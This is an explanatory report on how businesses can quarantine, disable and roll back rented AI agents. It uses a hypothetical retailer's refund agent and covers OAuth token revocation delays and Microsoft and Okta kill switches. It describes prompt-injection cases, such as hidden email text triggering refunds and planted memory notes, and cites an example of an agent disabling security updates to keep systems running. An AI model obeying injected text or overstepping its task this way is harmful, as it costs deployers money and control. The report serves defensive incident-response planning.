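# Isolating, Disabling and Rolling Back Third-Party AI Agents: How Ready Are the Businesses That Deploy Them?

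## What a business controls when it deploys another company's AI agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person to decide something. A chatbot that answers questions counts as an agent only if it can also take actions, such as cancelling an order.

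Many businesses rent their AI agents from other companies. The deployer is the business that uses an agent to serve its customers or staff. A vendor is any company that supplies the agent, the platform it runs on or the model it uses, so one agent may have several vendors.

In a hypothetical case, an online furniture retailer rents a customer-support agent from a software company. The agent answers customers by chat and email, looks up their orders in the retailer's database, and issues refunds of up to $100 through a payment company. The software company runs the agent on its own servers and rents the model from an AI developer. Every refund therefore involves four companies, but a customer with a complaint will call only the retailer.

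Suppose an outsider hijacks this agent, taking control of what it does or of the credentials it holds. Can the retailer cut the agent off, stop it and undo what it did, and how long would that take? Keeping attackers out is a separate subject, and no deployer can count on succeeding at it. Language models process instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker who plants text in what an agent reads can pass it off as an instruction, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability, and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. Preventive measures affect readiness only where they change how much a deployer has to contain or undo.

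### The layers of a rented agent

Anthropic divides an agent into four components, while the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) uses ten layers. Six parts are enough for someone who needs to stop an agent.

The model is the bottom layer, which reads text and proposes the next action. The retailer cannot switch it off. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out who is responsible for each part of an AI system under different rental arrangements. For fully managed software, which includes customer-service chatbots, it gives the customer (here, the retailer) no role at the model layer. The AI developer could cut off the software company's account, but that would presumably also disable the agent at every other shop that rents it.

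The agent platform is the software layer above the model that feeds it context, carries out the actions it proposes and keeps track of unfinished work. Engineers call this layer the harness, the term used in United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026). The software company runs the platform, and the retailer may get an off switch on a settings page. Under CoSAI's division of labour for agent platforms, the provider supplies the override mechanisms and monitoring dashboards, and the customer writes the override policy and escalation rules. The retailer therefore decides when to stop the agent, using a control that another company designed.

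The retailer mostly controls the instructions and settings, which cover the returns policy, the tools the agent may use and the $100 limit on refunds. Setting that limit to zero would stop the loss of money while still letting the agent answer questions about delivery, but only if ordinary software enforces the limit. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, an attacker's text may override it, which is why David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model.

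Agents may also have a memory, which consists of notes on past conversations that the model reads back later. A false note, such as "this customer is entitled to a refund on every order", remains after the conversation in which it was planted and can survive a restart. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) has separate response playbooks for memory injection and prompt injection. In the retailer's case, the notes are stored on the software company's servers, and the product determines whether the retailer can read, freeze or delete them.

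Connectors link the agent to the order database, the mailbox and the payment company. Each connector needs a credential, often a short-lived access token that lets it into the system and a longer-lived refresh token for obtaining new access tokens. The software company stores the tokens and can cut the connection by deleting its copies. The retailer administers the order database and can also cut the connection by revoking the tokens there, which invalidates them before they expire. The retailer needs nobody's permission to do this, although the revocation may not take effect immediately.

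Finally, the retailer can act on the business systems themselves. It can lock the agent's account in the order database, or ask the payment company to suspend all refunds, including those issued by human staff. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a scenario that gives a reason to have the option of suspending refunds. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its support agent and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on the old approval, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A retailer in that position could switch off the support agent and still lose money through the billing agent.

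### Isolating, disabling and rolling back

Isolating an agent, or quarantining it, means cutting it off from users, tools and data while keeping it intact for investigation. Disabling it means stopping it from running and withdrawing its access. Rolling it back means returning the agent, its settings or the data it changed to an earlier known state. A business can be good at one of these and unable to do another.

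Hiding the chat window on the retailer's website doesn't isolate the agent, which still answers email. A proper quarantine closes both channels and every connector, and leaves the memory and logs where investigators can read them. Deleting the agent would also stop it, but might destroy the evidence. CoSAI warns that an agent's session history, including its past tool calls, may also count as a record under data regulations.

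Disabling an agent fully requires revoking its credentials as well as stopping its software. Suppose a thief copied the agent's credential for the payment company before anyone at the retailer switched the agent off. The payment company checks whether the credential is valid and has no reason to check whether the agent is running, so the thief can go on issuing refunds until the credential expires or someone revokes it.

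Rolling back is the most limited of the three controls. The retailer may restore Friday's settings, memory and even order records, but an email that the agent sent on Saturday stays in the customer's inbox, and the refund stays in the customer's account. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (2026) traces the limits of agent checkpoints (saved copies of an agent's state) back to it. The retailer can then only take a compensating action, a new action that offsets one nobody can reverse. It can refund a wrong charge, but to recover a wrong refund it has to ask the customer for the money back, and some customers will not answer.

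Restoring an agent can add to the harm. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a restored agent words its requests slightly differently the second time, so outside systems can treat them as new. The agent may then re-send a payment or grant a revoked permission again. More generally, *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring even an exact checkpoint can combine an internal state with outside facts that never existed alongside it. If the retailer restores its agent to the minute before a refund, the agent may well issue that refund again.

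### Three kinds of trouble

Which control a business should use depends on what went wrong. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early paper on the subject, distinguishes an agent's failures, where it does its job badly or harmfully, from its vulnerabilities, where an attacker can co-opt it. When the agent comes from another company, the choice also depends on where the attacker gets in.

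In a prompt injection, the attacker can reach the agent through the same channel customers use. An email to the retailer's support address might carry hidden text stating that the sender's last five orders all qualify for refunds. The agent reads the text and issues the refunds using its own legitimate access. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the logs then show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. David C advises organisations to assume the damage will be the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At the retailer, that means reading orders and taking up to $100 at a time, as many times as the payment company allows. Closing the refund connector stops the losses, but the agent's memory may still hold the planted text.

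An attacker who steals the agent's credentials from the software company can call the retailer's order database directly, bypassing the agent and any guardrail on its platform. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists the theft of administrative credentials at a software provider as an example of an incident, because it endangers the data of the provider's customers. Switching off the agent does not stop the attacker unless it also withdraws the credentials. The retailer has to revoke them at its own end, and it may depend on the vendor to learn that they were stolen.

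A malfunction involves no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The retailer's agent might start refunding the full price of every late delivery after a change to the model. Such errors can compound. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), describes agents that make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. Turning the agent off works well in this case because nobody holds a copied credential, and the natural repair is to go back to a known-good version. But a malfunction can at first look just like a prompt injection or a theft, so a cautious deployer would withdraw the credentials anyway.

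### The stages of a response, and two clocks

Security teams call handling such events "incident response" and divide it into stages. NIST's 2012 guide listed preparation, detection, containment, eradication, recovery and review, in that order. Nelson and colleagues rearranged these into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) that run across the whole organisation. One reason was that recovery, which used to take a day or two, now often takes weeks or months. This means a deployer has to prepare for incidents, detect and contain them, recover from them and report them.

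To prepare for an incident, the retailer needs to list the agent's connectors, decide who may shut it off outside office hours, and read the contract. Nelson and colleagues think the contract should state whether a provider may deactivate a service on its own initiative. The retailer also needs records to detect an incident. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* recommends logging prompts, tool executions and changes to memory, but the software company would hold most of those logs.

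Before the agent returns to service, someone must also remove whatever the attacker left behind, such as the false note in its memory, and check any backup for tampering. Reporting to customers, regulators and partners happens alongside all these steps.

Two measures show how well a response went. Time to detect is the interval from the start of a compromise to its discovery. Time to contain is the interval from discovery until the attacker can do no more through the agent or, in a malfunction, until the agent can do no more damage. Suppose a thief starts using the retailer's stolen refund credential at six on Saturday evening and makes four false refunds an hour, at $80 each. A bookkeeper notices at nine on Monday morning, so the time to detect is 39 hours, during which the retailer loses $12,480 on 156 refunds. The retailer switches the agent off at 9.20, but the thief can still use the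 credential, and nobody thinks to revoke it until eleven. The time to contain is therefore two hours, which costs the retailer another $640.

On these figures, checking the refund totals on Sunday morning would save thousands, while a faster off switch would save very little. The speed of the off switch also matters when an agent works faster. Microsoft warns on its security blog that a faulty AI system could produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

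CoSAI's sample targets for human intervention are about a minute to pause an agent after a policy breach and about ten seconds to halt it after a safety violation. Both targets assume that a person or monitor has already noticed the problem, but O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that experts think agents may be taking unsanctioned actions inside businesses without the businesses' knowledge.

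### Who holds which switch

The deployer tends to be held responsible for what an agent does. In a Canadian case cited by CoSAI, an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The Cloud Security Alliance wants every agent to have an "Agent Owner" who is accountable for all its actions and cannot delegate that accountability. If the retailer is that owner, it is accountable for six layers but fully controls perhaps two. The table sets out the retailer's position; other products will divide control of the switches differently.

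| Layer | Who can stop it | What the retailer can do itself | What may continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI developer; the software company can stop calling it | Nothing directly | Use of stolen credentials |
| Agent platform | Software company; the retailer, if the product has an off switch | Turn the agent off | Use of stolen credentials |
| Instructions and settings | Mostly the retailer | Cut the refund limit to zero; remove tools | Order lookups, if that tool stays on; effects of planted memories |
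| Memory | Software company; the retailer, if the product allows it | Request a frozen copy, then have the notes cleared | New injections by chat or email |
| Connectors and credentials | The retailer at its own systems; the software company at its store of tokens | Revoke every credential | The agent's conversations with customers |
| Business systems | The retailer; the payment company for refunds | Lock the agent's account; ask for a halt to all refunds | The effects of emails and refunds that have already gone out |

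## How revoking an agent's access works, and why it can lag

The furniture retailer can revoke its support agent's tokens at the order database without anyone's permission, but because of how the tokens are designed, a thief with a copy may be able to keep reading orders for another hour. Connectors commonly follow OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one application limited access to data in another. Before OAuth, a business that wanted an outside application to read its data had to share a password. As Hardt explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), this gave the application far more access than it needed, and the business could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. OAuth gives each application its own credentials, which the business can revoke separately.

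### From consent to renewal

Four parties take part. The retailer owns the data, the software company's platform wants access to it, and the order database holds it. The fourth is the authorization server, or issuer, which hands out the tokens. The issuer may belong to whoever hosts the database or to a separate identity provider, such as Microsoft's Entra ID. A typical connection goes through five steps:

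1. **Consent.** An administrator at the retailer clicks "connect" in the agent's settings, signs in at the issuer and approves a list of permissions, such as reading orders. The software company never sees the administrator's password.
2. **Grant.** The issuer records the approval, which is the grant, and sends the platform a short code as proof of it.
3. **Tokens.** The platform identifies itself to the issuer and exchanges the code for an access token, usually with a refresh token as well.
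4. **Use.** The platform attaches the access token to each request it sends to the order database.
5. **Renewal.** When the access token expires, the platform sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token. No person has to approve this.

Entra ID access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, according to Microsoft, and administrators can set lifetimes from ten minutes to just under a day. Refresh tokens expire after 90 days without use but otherwise last until someone revokes them, and customers cannot change that. Google's idle limit appears to be six months, according to an undated reply on a developer forum, *Revoke refresh token through api*. A support agent that works every day never reaches either idle limit, so its access does not expire on its own. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft standard, addresses the expiry of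 both the refresh token and the approval behind it.

The issuer can refuse access each time a token comes up for renewal. Between renewals, how a service checks a token depends on its type. Some tokens are reference numbers that the service must look up with the issuer. Others are self-contained and carry the permissions and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature. Entra ID uses self-contained tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), published on the blog of the security firm ERNW, describes how a service verifies the signature, reads the expiry time and permissions, and lets the request through without contacting the issuer. This is quick, but the service can't tell whether the token has been revoked.

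### Deleting the grant or revoking the refresh token

The retailer's most direct option is to delete the grant on the issuer's administration page. The issuer will then refuse the next renewal. The software company can also disconnect its own platform by sending the refresh token to a special address at the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised this procedure. An issuer accepts such a request only from the application that received the token, so the retailer cannot send it for the software company. If the software company only deletes its own copies of the tokens, the agent loses access but any stolen copies still work.

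The standard, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, requires issuers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. When an issuer that can revoke both revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate every access token from the same grant. The standard allows for a delay while the revocation reaches all of the issuer's servers. The issuer returns the same success code whether it has just revoked a token or received an invalid one, so a responder who submits an out-of-date token by mistake will see "success" and may think the current token has been revoked. If the reply is that the service is unavailable, the responder must assume the token still exists.

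Even a correct revocation request reaches only the token's issuer, not a database that accepts self-contained tokens. Insinuator found that Entra ID does not offer the standard revocation procedure. After an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, a stolen access token may still work for up to 90 minutes.

The refresh token is still the one a deployer should worry about most, because a thief who can use it can keep getting new access tokens. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the IETF, which maintains the OAuth standards, describes two defences. The issuer can cryptographically tie the refresh token to one copy of the application, so that it is useless elsewhere, or it can replace the refresh token at every renewal and cancel the old one. With the second defence, if a thief and the agent both hold the same token, one of them will eventually present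 a cancelled copy. The issuer can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the current token and the retailer has to give consent again.

The IETF requires one of these defences only for applications that cannot keep a secret, such as apps on a customer's phone. A platform on a vendor's servers normally has a secret that it must present along with the refresh token. This helps if only the refresh token leaks, but someone who has broken into the vendor's servers may well find both.

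### Checking each token with its issuer

The database could instead ask the issuer about each token as it arrives. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes this exchange, in which the database forwards the token and the issuer replies that it is active or inactive. If the token has been revoked, the issuer reports it as inactive and the database rejects the request. This also works for self-contained tokens, as long as the database asks the issuer about them.

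Each check adds a trip across the network. To save time, a database may store the answer temporarily, but Richer warns that this makes its information less current. If it stores answers for two minutes, a revoked token can keep working for up to two minutes. Microsoft believes that checking every call would take too many resources at its scale, and Entra ID does not offer such a check, according to Insinuator. There was also a proposal to publish a list of revoked tokens that services could consult, but it expired without becoming a standard.

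The retailer cannot add this check from a settings page if the database and the issuer do not support it, but the retailer can ask whether they do before buying the connector.

### Sending revocation events between services

It takes less work for the issuer to notify other services only when something changes. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one service sends security events to another, which can receive them as they happen or collect them at intervals. The events can concern people, devices, applications or automated accounts. A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events. One of them, "session revoked", can cover every session that matches a particular user, device and customer organisation.

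The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final standards in September 2025. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters, but Tulshibagwale is not a neutral observer, as a co-author of the standards and the technology chief of a company that has adopted them. Adoption also doesn't guarantee that access will be cut, because the framework lets each installation decide whether to treat an event as information or as an order to cut access. A service can therefore receive a "session revoked" event and leave the session running while still complying with the standard.

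Under Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), Entra ID notifies subscribed services when an administrator disables a user's account or revokes all the user's refresh tokens. Those services then reject the user's access token, even if it has not expired, and send the application back to Entra ID to sign in again. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but says the delay may reach 15 minutes.

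ERNW measured shorter delays. Its testers triggered each kind of event three times on four Microsoft services and tried the token every ten seconds until it failed. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, which handles email, often took up to five minutes. Rules about network location took effect immediately every time. ERNW acknowledges that three runs per test are too few to establish the longest possible delay, so a cautious deployer would still plan for 15 minutes.

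CAE's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its speed. ERNW obtained readable access tokens for 740 Microsoft services, and only 33 of those services, about 4.5%, supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, where businesses store passwords and keys, showed no sign of supporting it. The application also has to request a CAE token, so a thief with a refresh token that is not tied to a device can request an ordinary access token instead. Other companies have no public way to add their own services to CAE, so a retailer whose order database runs outside Microsoft's services gets little from it.

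CAE tokens can also last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on events to end them early. A missed event can therefore leave access open for much longer than it would with a standard token. Only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long tokens, and administrators can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

Coverage is even narrower for an agent that signs in as an application rather than as a member of staff. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the common gateway to Microsoft 365 data, and the developer must opt in. It supports applications that a business runs for its own use. Microsoft's related rules for blocking risky applications exclude other companies' cloud software and any application that serves many customer organisations,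 so they probably exclude most rented agents.

An administrator can revoke an application's access by marking the application as compromised, but only if its tokens support continuous access evaluation (CAE), according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Even then, it may be wise to test the control before relying on it. michev.info's undated post *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a session in which CAE for applications did not behave as Microsoft had documented. The first suspected cause was a missing licence.

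### What a delay costs

Suppose a thief has copied the agent's tokens for the retailer's order database. The issuer created the current access token at 10:00, and it lasts 60 minutes. At 10:10 an administrator revokes the refresh token. The thief, who is copying 200 records a minute, can continue until the database stops accepting the access token.

| How the database stops accepting the token | Access ends | Further records copied |
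|---|---|---|
| It checks with the issuer on every call | 10:10 | None |
| It checks, but remembers answers for two minutes | 10:12 at the latest | Up to 400 |
| An event arrives after five minutes | 10:15 | 1,000 |
| An event arrives after 15 minutes | 10:25 | 3,000 |
| The 60-minute token expires | 11:00 | 10,000 |
| A 28-hour token expires because no event arrived | 14:00 the next day | 334,000 |

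Revoking the refresh token was still worthwhile in every case, because otherwise the thief could have renewed the access token indefinitely. But an attentive thief would renew the access token before it expired. By using the refresh token at 10:09, the thief could get a new 60-minute access token that works until 11:09 and copy 11,800 records after the revocation.

Ten-minute tokens would cap the loss at 2,000 records. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes as a general remedy but gave up on them because they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. Shorter lifetimes may work better for a single connector to sensitive data than for a whole company.

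The retailer may not have to wait for the token to expire. If the order database checks its own list of accounts on every request, locking the agent's account there stops the thief immediately, even though the token hasn't expired. The retailer should find out whether its database does this before an incident, because waiting for the token to expire could expose 10,000 records.

### Credentials that token revocation misses

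Many systems also accept a static API key, a long string that works until someone deletes or replaces it. The key doesn't depend on an OAuth grant, so deleting the agent's grant doesn't disable it. If the retailer pasted one key from the payment company into both its accounting software and the agent's settings, deleting the key would stop a thief from using it but would also cut off the accounting software. OAuth was meant to solve this same problem with shared passwords. Someone at the retailer needs to know everywhere the key is used before deleting it with confidence.

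Shared service accounts, which several programs use to sign in, cause similar trouble. If the agent and the warehouse software share an account, locking it halts both, and the logs may not show which made a given request. Changing the account's password may not cut off the agent. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* exempts scripts that run on its Apps Script service from revocation, even those that read mail. Some email connections that use OAuth also continue until their access token expires.

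The hardest credentials to find are those that a thief copies out of the connected systems. The retailer's agent can read the support mailbox, where an employee may have emailed a colleague the password to the courier's website. Revoking the agent's mailbox token stops further reading, but the courier's website will still accept the password because it has no connection to the token. In 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to reach customer data, which they searched for secrets like these. After such a theft, the retailer has to search everything the agent could read and change each exposed password or key at the system that accepts it. This can take far longer than cutting off the agent, though keeping passwords out of the agent's reach shortens the work.

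### Sub-agents with their own credentials

Some agents delegate work to sub-agents. A retailer's coordinating agent might receive a complaint about a broken chair, then start one sub-agent to look up the order and another to issue the refund. If the retailer stops the coordinating agent, the refund sub-agent may carry on, because it is a separate program with work left to do and possibly its own credential.

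Revoking the coordinator's refresh token does not solve this. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a revocation extends only to other tokens from the same grant. If the refund sub-agent has its own grant, or a static key for the payment company, it keeps its access. The coordinator also cannot revoke the sub-agent's tokens if the issuer has registered the two as separate applications.

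In a safer design, only the coordinator's platform holds a refresh token. OAuth already allows this, since an application can use one refresh token to obtain extra access tokens with fewer permissions and shorter lifetimes (Hardt). The platform could give the refund sub-agent a ten-minute access token that works only for refunds and that the sub-agent cannot renew. If the sub-agent received its token at 10:08 and the retailer revoked the refresh token at 10:10, the sub-agent would lose access by 10:18. Any sub-agents it started would have to follow the same rule.

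A single grant will rarely cover all of the agents' access, because the order database and the payment company probably rely on different issuers. The retailer therefore needs a list of every grant and key that the coordinator or its sub-agents can use, and where to revoke each one. Shared Signals events might shorten the job if the platform registers the whole group of agents as one application. A single event about that application could then reach every subscribed service, though services would not be required to act on it.

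Revoking a sub-agent's credentials also does not cancel its unfinished tasks. A refund that fails at 10:20 for lack of a valid token may stay in a queue and go through the next morning, when the retailer reconnects the agent. The platform should cancel the coordinator's outstanding tasks, including those it has handed to sub-agents, before anyone restores access.

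## What vendors' documentation lets a deployer switch off

Revoking tokens requires someone who knows how each connector works. Vendors also offer simpler controls, such as a button that blocks an agent, and their product documentation is the main public evidence of what these controls do. The documentation can show that a control exists, who may use it and which agents it covers, but not that it works during an attack. It also often omits how long the control takes to act.

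### Quarantine in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building and running business agents, administrators can quarantine an agent by sending a command to Microsoft's servers. Microsoft also documents commands for checking whether an agent is in quarantine and for releasing it. Each command applies to one agent, identified by its own ID and the ID of its environment.

The administrator needs one of three roles (global, AI or Power Platform administrator). The business must also have registered an application with permission to send these commands. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent ran on Copilot Studio and its staff first read the instructions on the Saturday evening of the theft. They would have to find an administrator, register the application, grant the permission and look up two IDs before they could isolate the agent. They could instead have done all of this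 in advance and kept the finished command ready.

Users and makers (the people who build agents) can still see a quarantined agent, but nobody can use it. Makers can edit it but not test it. This mostly fits the definition of isolation, since the agent remains available to investigators, although an edit could compromise the evidence. Microsoft presents quarantine largely as a compliance tool, for agents that break a data policy or lack the right paperwork. Its instructions don't cover how fast quarantine takes effect, whether it interrupts a task in progress or what happens to the agent's tokens, so a cautious retailer would also revoke the tokens.

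Quarantine does not work on classic chatbots, an older type of Copilot Studio bot. The server now rejects the command with error 405, "Method Not Allowed". It used to return "200 OK", the web's standard code for success, even though the chatbot stayed available, as Microsoft acknowledged in an earlier version of the instructions. A script would have recorded a successful quarantine while the chatbot went on answering customers. The new error is an improvement because administrators can see that they need another way to stop the chatbot. Even with a newer agent, it makes sense to check the quarantine by sending the agent a message to see whether it replies.

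### Blocking an agent in Microsoft 365

Administrators can block an agent without programming in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where businesses manage Microsoft's office software. They select the agent, choose "Block" and confirm, after which nobody in the organisation can use it. Microsoft's documentation states no delay for blocking. Deleting an agent can take up to 24 hours to reach every user, though people who still see the agent cannot interact with it. Deletion also permanently removes the agent's files, so it is a poor choice if anyone needs to investigate.

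Where a block applies depends on the product used to build the agent. A block on an agent from Copilot Studio or Agent Builder (a simpler tool within Microsoft 365 Copilot) applies in Copilot and in other Microsoft products such as Outlook and Teams. A block on an agent from SharePoint (the file-sharing service) or Foundry (the developer platform) applies only in Copilot Chat. Microsoft's *MC1169070*, a notice to administrators, confirms that blocking a SharePoint agent does not affect OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams. An employee could therefore still use a blocked agent by opening it from SharePoint.

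Microsoft names only its own products as affected, so the block might not stop a retailer's agent from talking to customers on the retailer's website.

Administrators can also switch off agents for the whole organisation, though the agents can take up to 24 hours to disappear for users, according to Microsoft's 2025 instructions. Since December 2025, two of Microsoft's own agents, Researcher and Analyst, have stayed available to everyone with a Copilot licence even when agents are off (Microsoft, *MC1185442*, 2025). An administrator who wants to stop them has to block each one separately.

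### Blocking many agents at once

A business may need to block dozens of agents quickly, for example after learning that a vendor behind many of them has lost its credentials. Scripting this requires a programming interface. Microsoft offers one for managing agents, but using it requires a licence for Agent 365, its product for overseeing agents, according to an April 2026 update to Microsoft's *MC1173195* (2025).

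In late July 2026, michev.info's *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365* complained that only the commands for listing and reading about agents had left beta, while those for managing them were still in a beta version the blog called unsupported. The management commands also required a signed-in person, so a monitoring program could not block an agent by itself. The blog objected to paying extra for an interface that did less than the admin center, where the same controls were free. Blocking all 251 agents in the blogger's own organisation by hand would take just over two hours at 30 seconds each.

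This is one administrator's blog, and its tone is irritated, but it shows the commands used, so other administrators can repeat them. An earlier post, michev.info's *First iteration of Agent 365 APIs now available on the Graph*, found that Microsoft had documented commands for blocking and unblocking agents before either worked. michev.info's *Primer*, on bulk actions, reported that changes to who could use an agent showed up in the admin center but not when the settings were read back through the interface. In an emergency, someone checking through the interface might conclude that a successful change had failed.

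Microsoft may have fixed some of this since July. It has added bulk actions to the admin center, but those described in *MC1308854* install Microsoft's own agents and find new owners for agents that lack one, and neither action stops an agent. More usefully, Microsoft lists automatic blocking of risky agents among the rules that administrators can set. A business that keeps a list of its Copilot Studio agents' IDs could also use a script to send the quarantine command for each agent.

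### Withdrawing an agent's identity

Blocking and quarantine keep people away from an agent, while Microsoft's Entra ID can stop the agent itself from obtaining tokens. Newer agents have an "agent identity", a type of account designed for agents. *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable a single identity or a blueprint, the template behind a group of identities. An administrator can also use Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules for granting tokens, to place a reversible hold on every agent in the organisation.

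A complete hold takes three rules, because an agent can sign in with its own identity, use an account like a person's, or act for a person who has signed in to it. Microsoft recommends first running each rule in "report-only" mode, which shows what the rule would affect without blocking anything. It therefore makes sense to create and test the rules before an incident, so that an administrator only has to turn them on when one happens. The rules require a paid licence, Entra ID P1.

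The hold may stop useful agents and some of Microsoft's own features. It can also miss agents built in earlier versions of Copilot Studio or Foundry, which may have ordinary application accounts that rules for agent identities do not cover. To rely on the hold, a deployer needs to know which type of account each of its agents has.

According to Microsoft, Entra ID applies these rules when an agent asks for a token, typically after the old one expires or after a critical event. An agent with a fresh token may therefore keep working for a while. Session controls and location rules are among the features that do not apply to agent identities, according to Microsoft Tech Community. Location rules were the fastest control in ERNW's tests.

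### Okta's kill switch

Okta sells identity management to businesses that use software from many vendors. It made its product for AI agents generally available on April 30, 2026 (Okta, 2026). Okta says the product can import agents from Salesforce's Agentforce, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and ServiceNow's AI Platform, so a deployer can manage them together.

Okta's descriptions of the kill switch differ. In an announcement, Okta promised that a feature called Universal Logout for AI Agents could "instantly revoke all access tokens". Its product datasheet described only a manual switch that prevents new token requests and future authorizations. According to an Okta support article, an administrator had to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server, and existing tokens would still work until they expired unless someone revoked them separately.

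A deployer should plan around the support article, which tells administrators what to do. Someone at the retailer who had read only the announcement might disable the agent's record and leave the other two steps undone. The third step, disabling an authorization server, would presumably also cut off any other application that relies on it. Nothing triggered the switch automatically, so Okta advised customers who wanted a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and write a manual procedure.

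Okta's Agent Gateway, a newer feature, can block an agent whose tokens have not expired. It sits between an agent and its tools and refuses requests from any agent that an administrator has deactivated. Deactivation usually takes effect within seconds, according to the December 2, 2026 notes in Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026). On that date the gateway was available only in Okta's Preview environment, which receives new features before the main one. It works with any agent that can connect to an outside server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Okta names Agentforce, AgentCore and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples. The gateway also keeps the connected systems' credentials away from the agent, so a hijacked agent cannot leak them.

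The gateway can only refuse requests that pass through it. If the retailer's software company connects directly to the payment company, deactivating the agent in Okta will not stop refunds. The retailer would need to route the connection through the gateway when it first sets up the agent, if the software company allows it.

Deactivation also leaves the agent's own credentials in place, according to Okta. Once reactivated, the agent has to sign in again, but a thief with a copy of its private key might be able to sign in too. The retailer should replace the key before reactivating the agent. Okta allows an administrator to deactivate a key only if the agent has at least two, so the retailer has to add the new key before deactivating the old one. Administrators can also switch off individual connections, which would let the retailer stop refunds while the agent continues to look up orders.

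In November 2026, Okta extended its agent controls to agents that serve a business's customers. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists action logging and session revocation among the features. These controls are closer to what the furniture retailer needs than controls for agents that serve staff.

### The controls compared

In this table, "not stated" means the documentation for that control does not cover the point. Another feature from the same vendor may still provide it.

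| | Copilot Studio quarantine | Microsoft 365 block | Entra ID identity controls | Okta deactivation without the gateway | Okta deactivation with the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops one agent or all | One per command | One; a separate setting covers most agents | One, a group that shares a blueprint, or all with agent identities | One | One |
| Ends running sessions | Not stated | Not stated | Stops new tokens; current ones may work until they expire | Current tokens work until they expire or someone revokes them | Refuses further requests, even with a current token |
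| Withdraws connectors | Not stated | Not stated | Refuses new tokens for systems that Entra ID protects | Can switch off each connection separately | Closes all connections that run through the gateway |
| Restores an earlier version | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pins a model version | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Provides logs | Current status and time of last change | Not stated | Sign-in and audit logs | Tool calls, access attempts and decisions, which customers can export | The same, plus requests refused after deactivation |
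| Stated time to take effect | None | None for a block; up to 24 hours for the setting that covers most agents | None | "Instant" in marketing, but current tokens can outlast it | Usually within seconds |

The fast time in the last column applies only at Okta's gateway. It doesn't include the time someone needs to notice the problem, find the right administrator and press the button.

### Earlier versions and pinned models

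All five controls stop an agent or cut its access, but the vendors' documentation doesn't present any of them as a way to repair the agent. If an attacker has planted a false note in a Copilot Studio agent's memory, the note will presumably still be there when the agent leaves quarantine, unless someone has removed it. The deployer needs a separate way to restore an earlier version of the agent.

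Before relying on a product's option to restore an earlier version of an agent, the deployer should find out what a version includes. If it includes the instructions and the list of tools but not the memory, restoring Friday's version would undo later tampering with a refund rule in the instructions but leave a false note saved to memory on Saturday.

The model can change as well. Pinning a model means staying on one version instead of moving automatically to the newest. Suppose the software company moves its agents to a new model on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the retailer's agent begins refunding the full price of every late delivery. Restoring last week's instructions may not help, because the new model could respond differently to the same instructions. If the AI developer still offers the old version, the software company can return to it. The retailer would have to ask the software company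 to do this, unless the product has a setting for choosing the model version.

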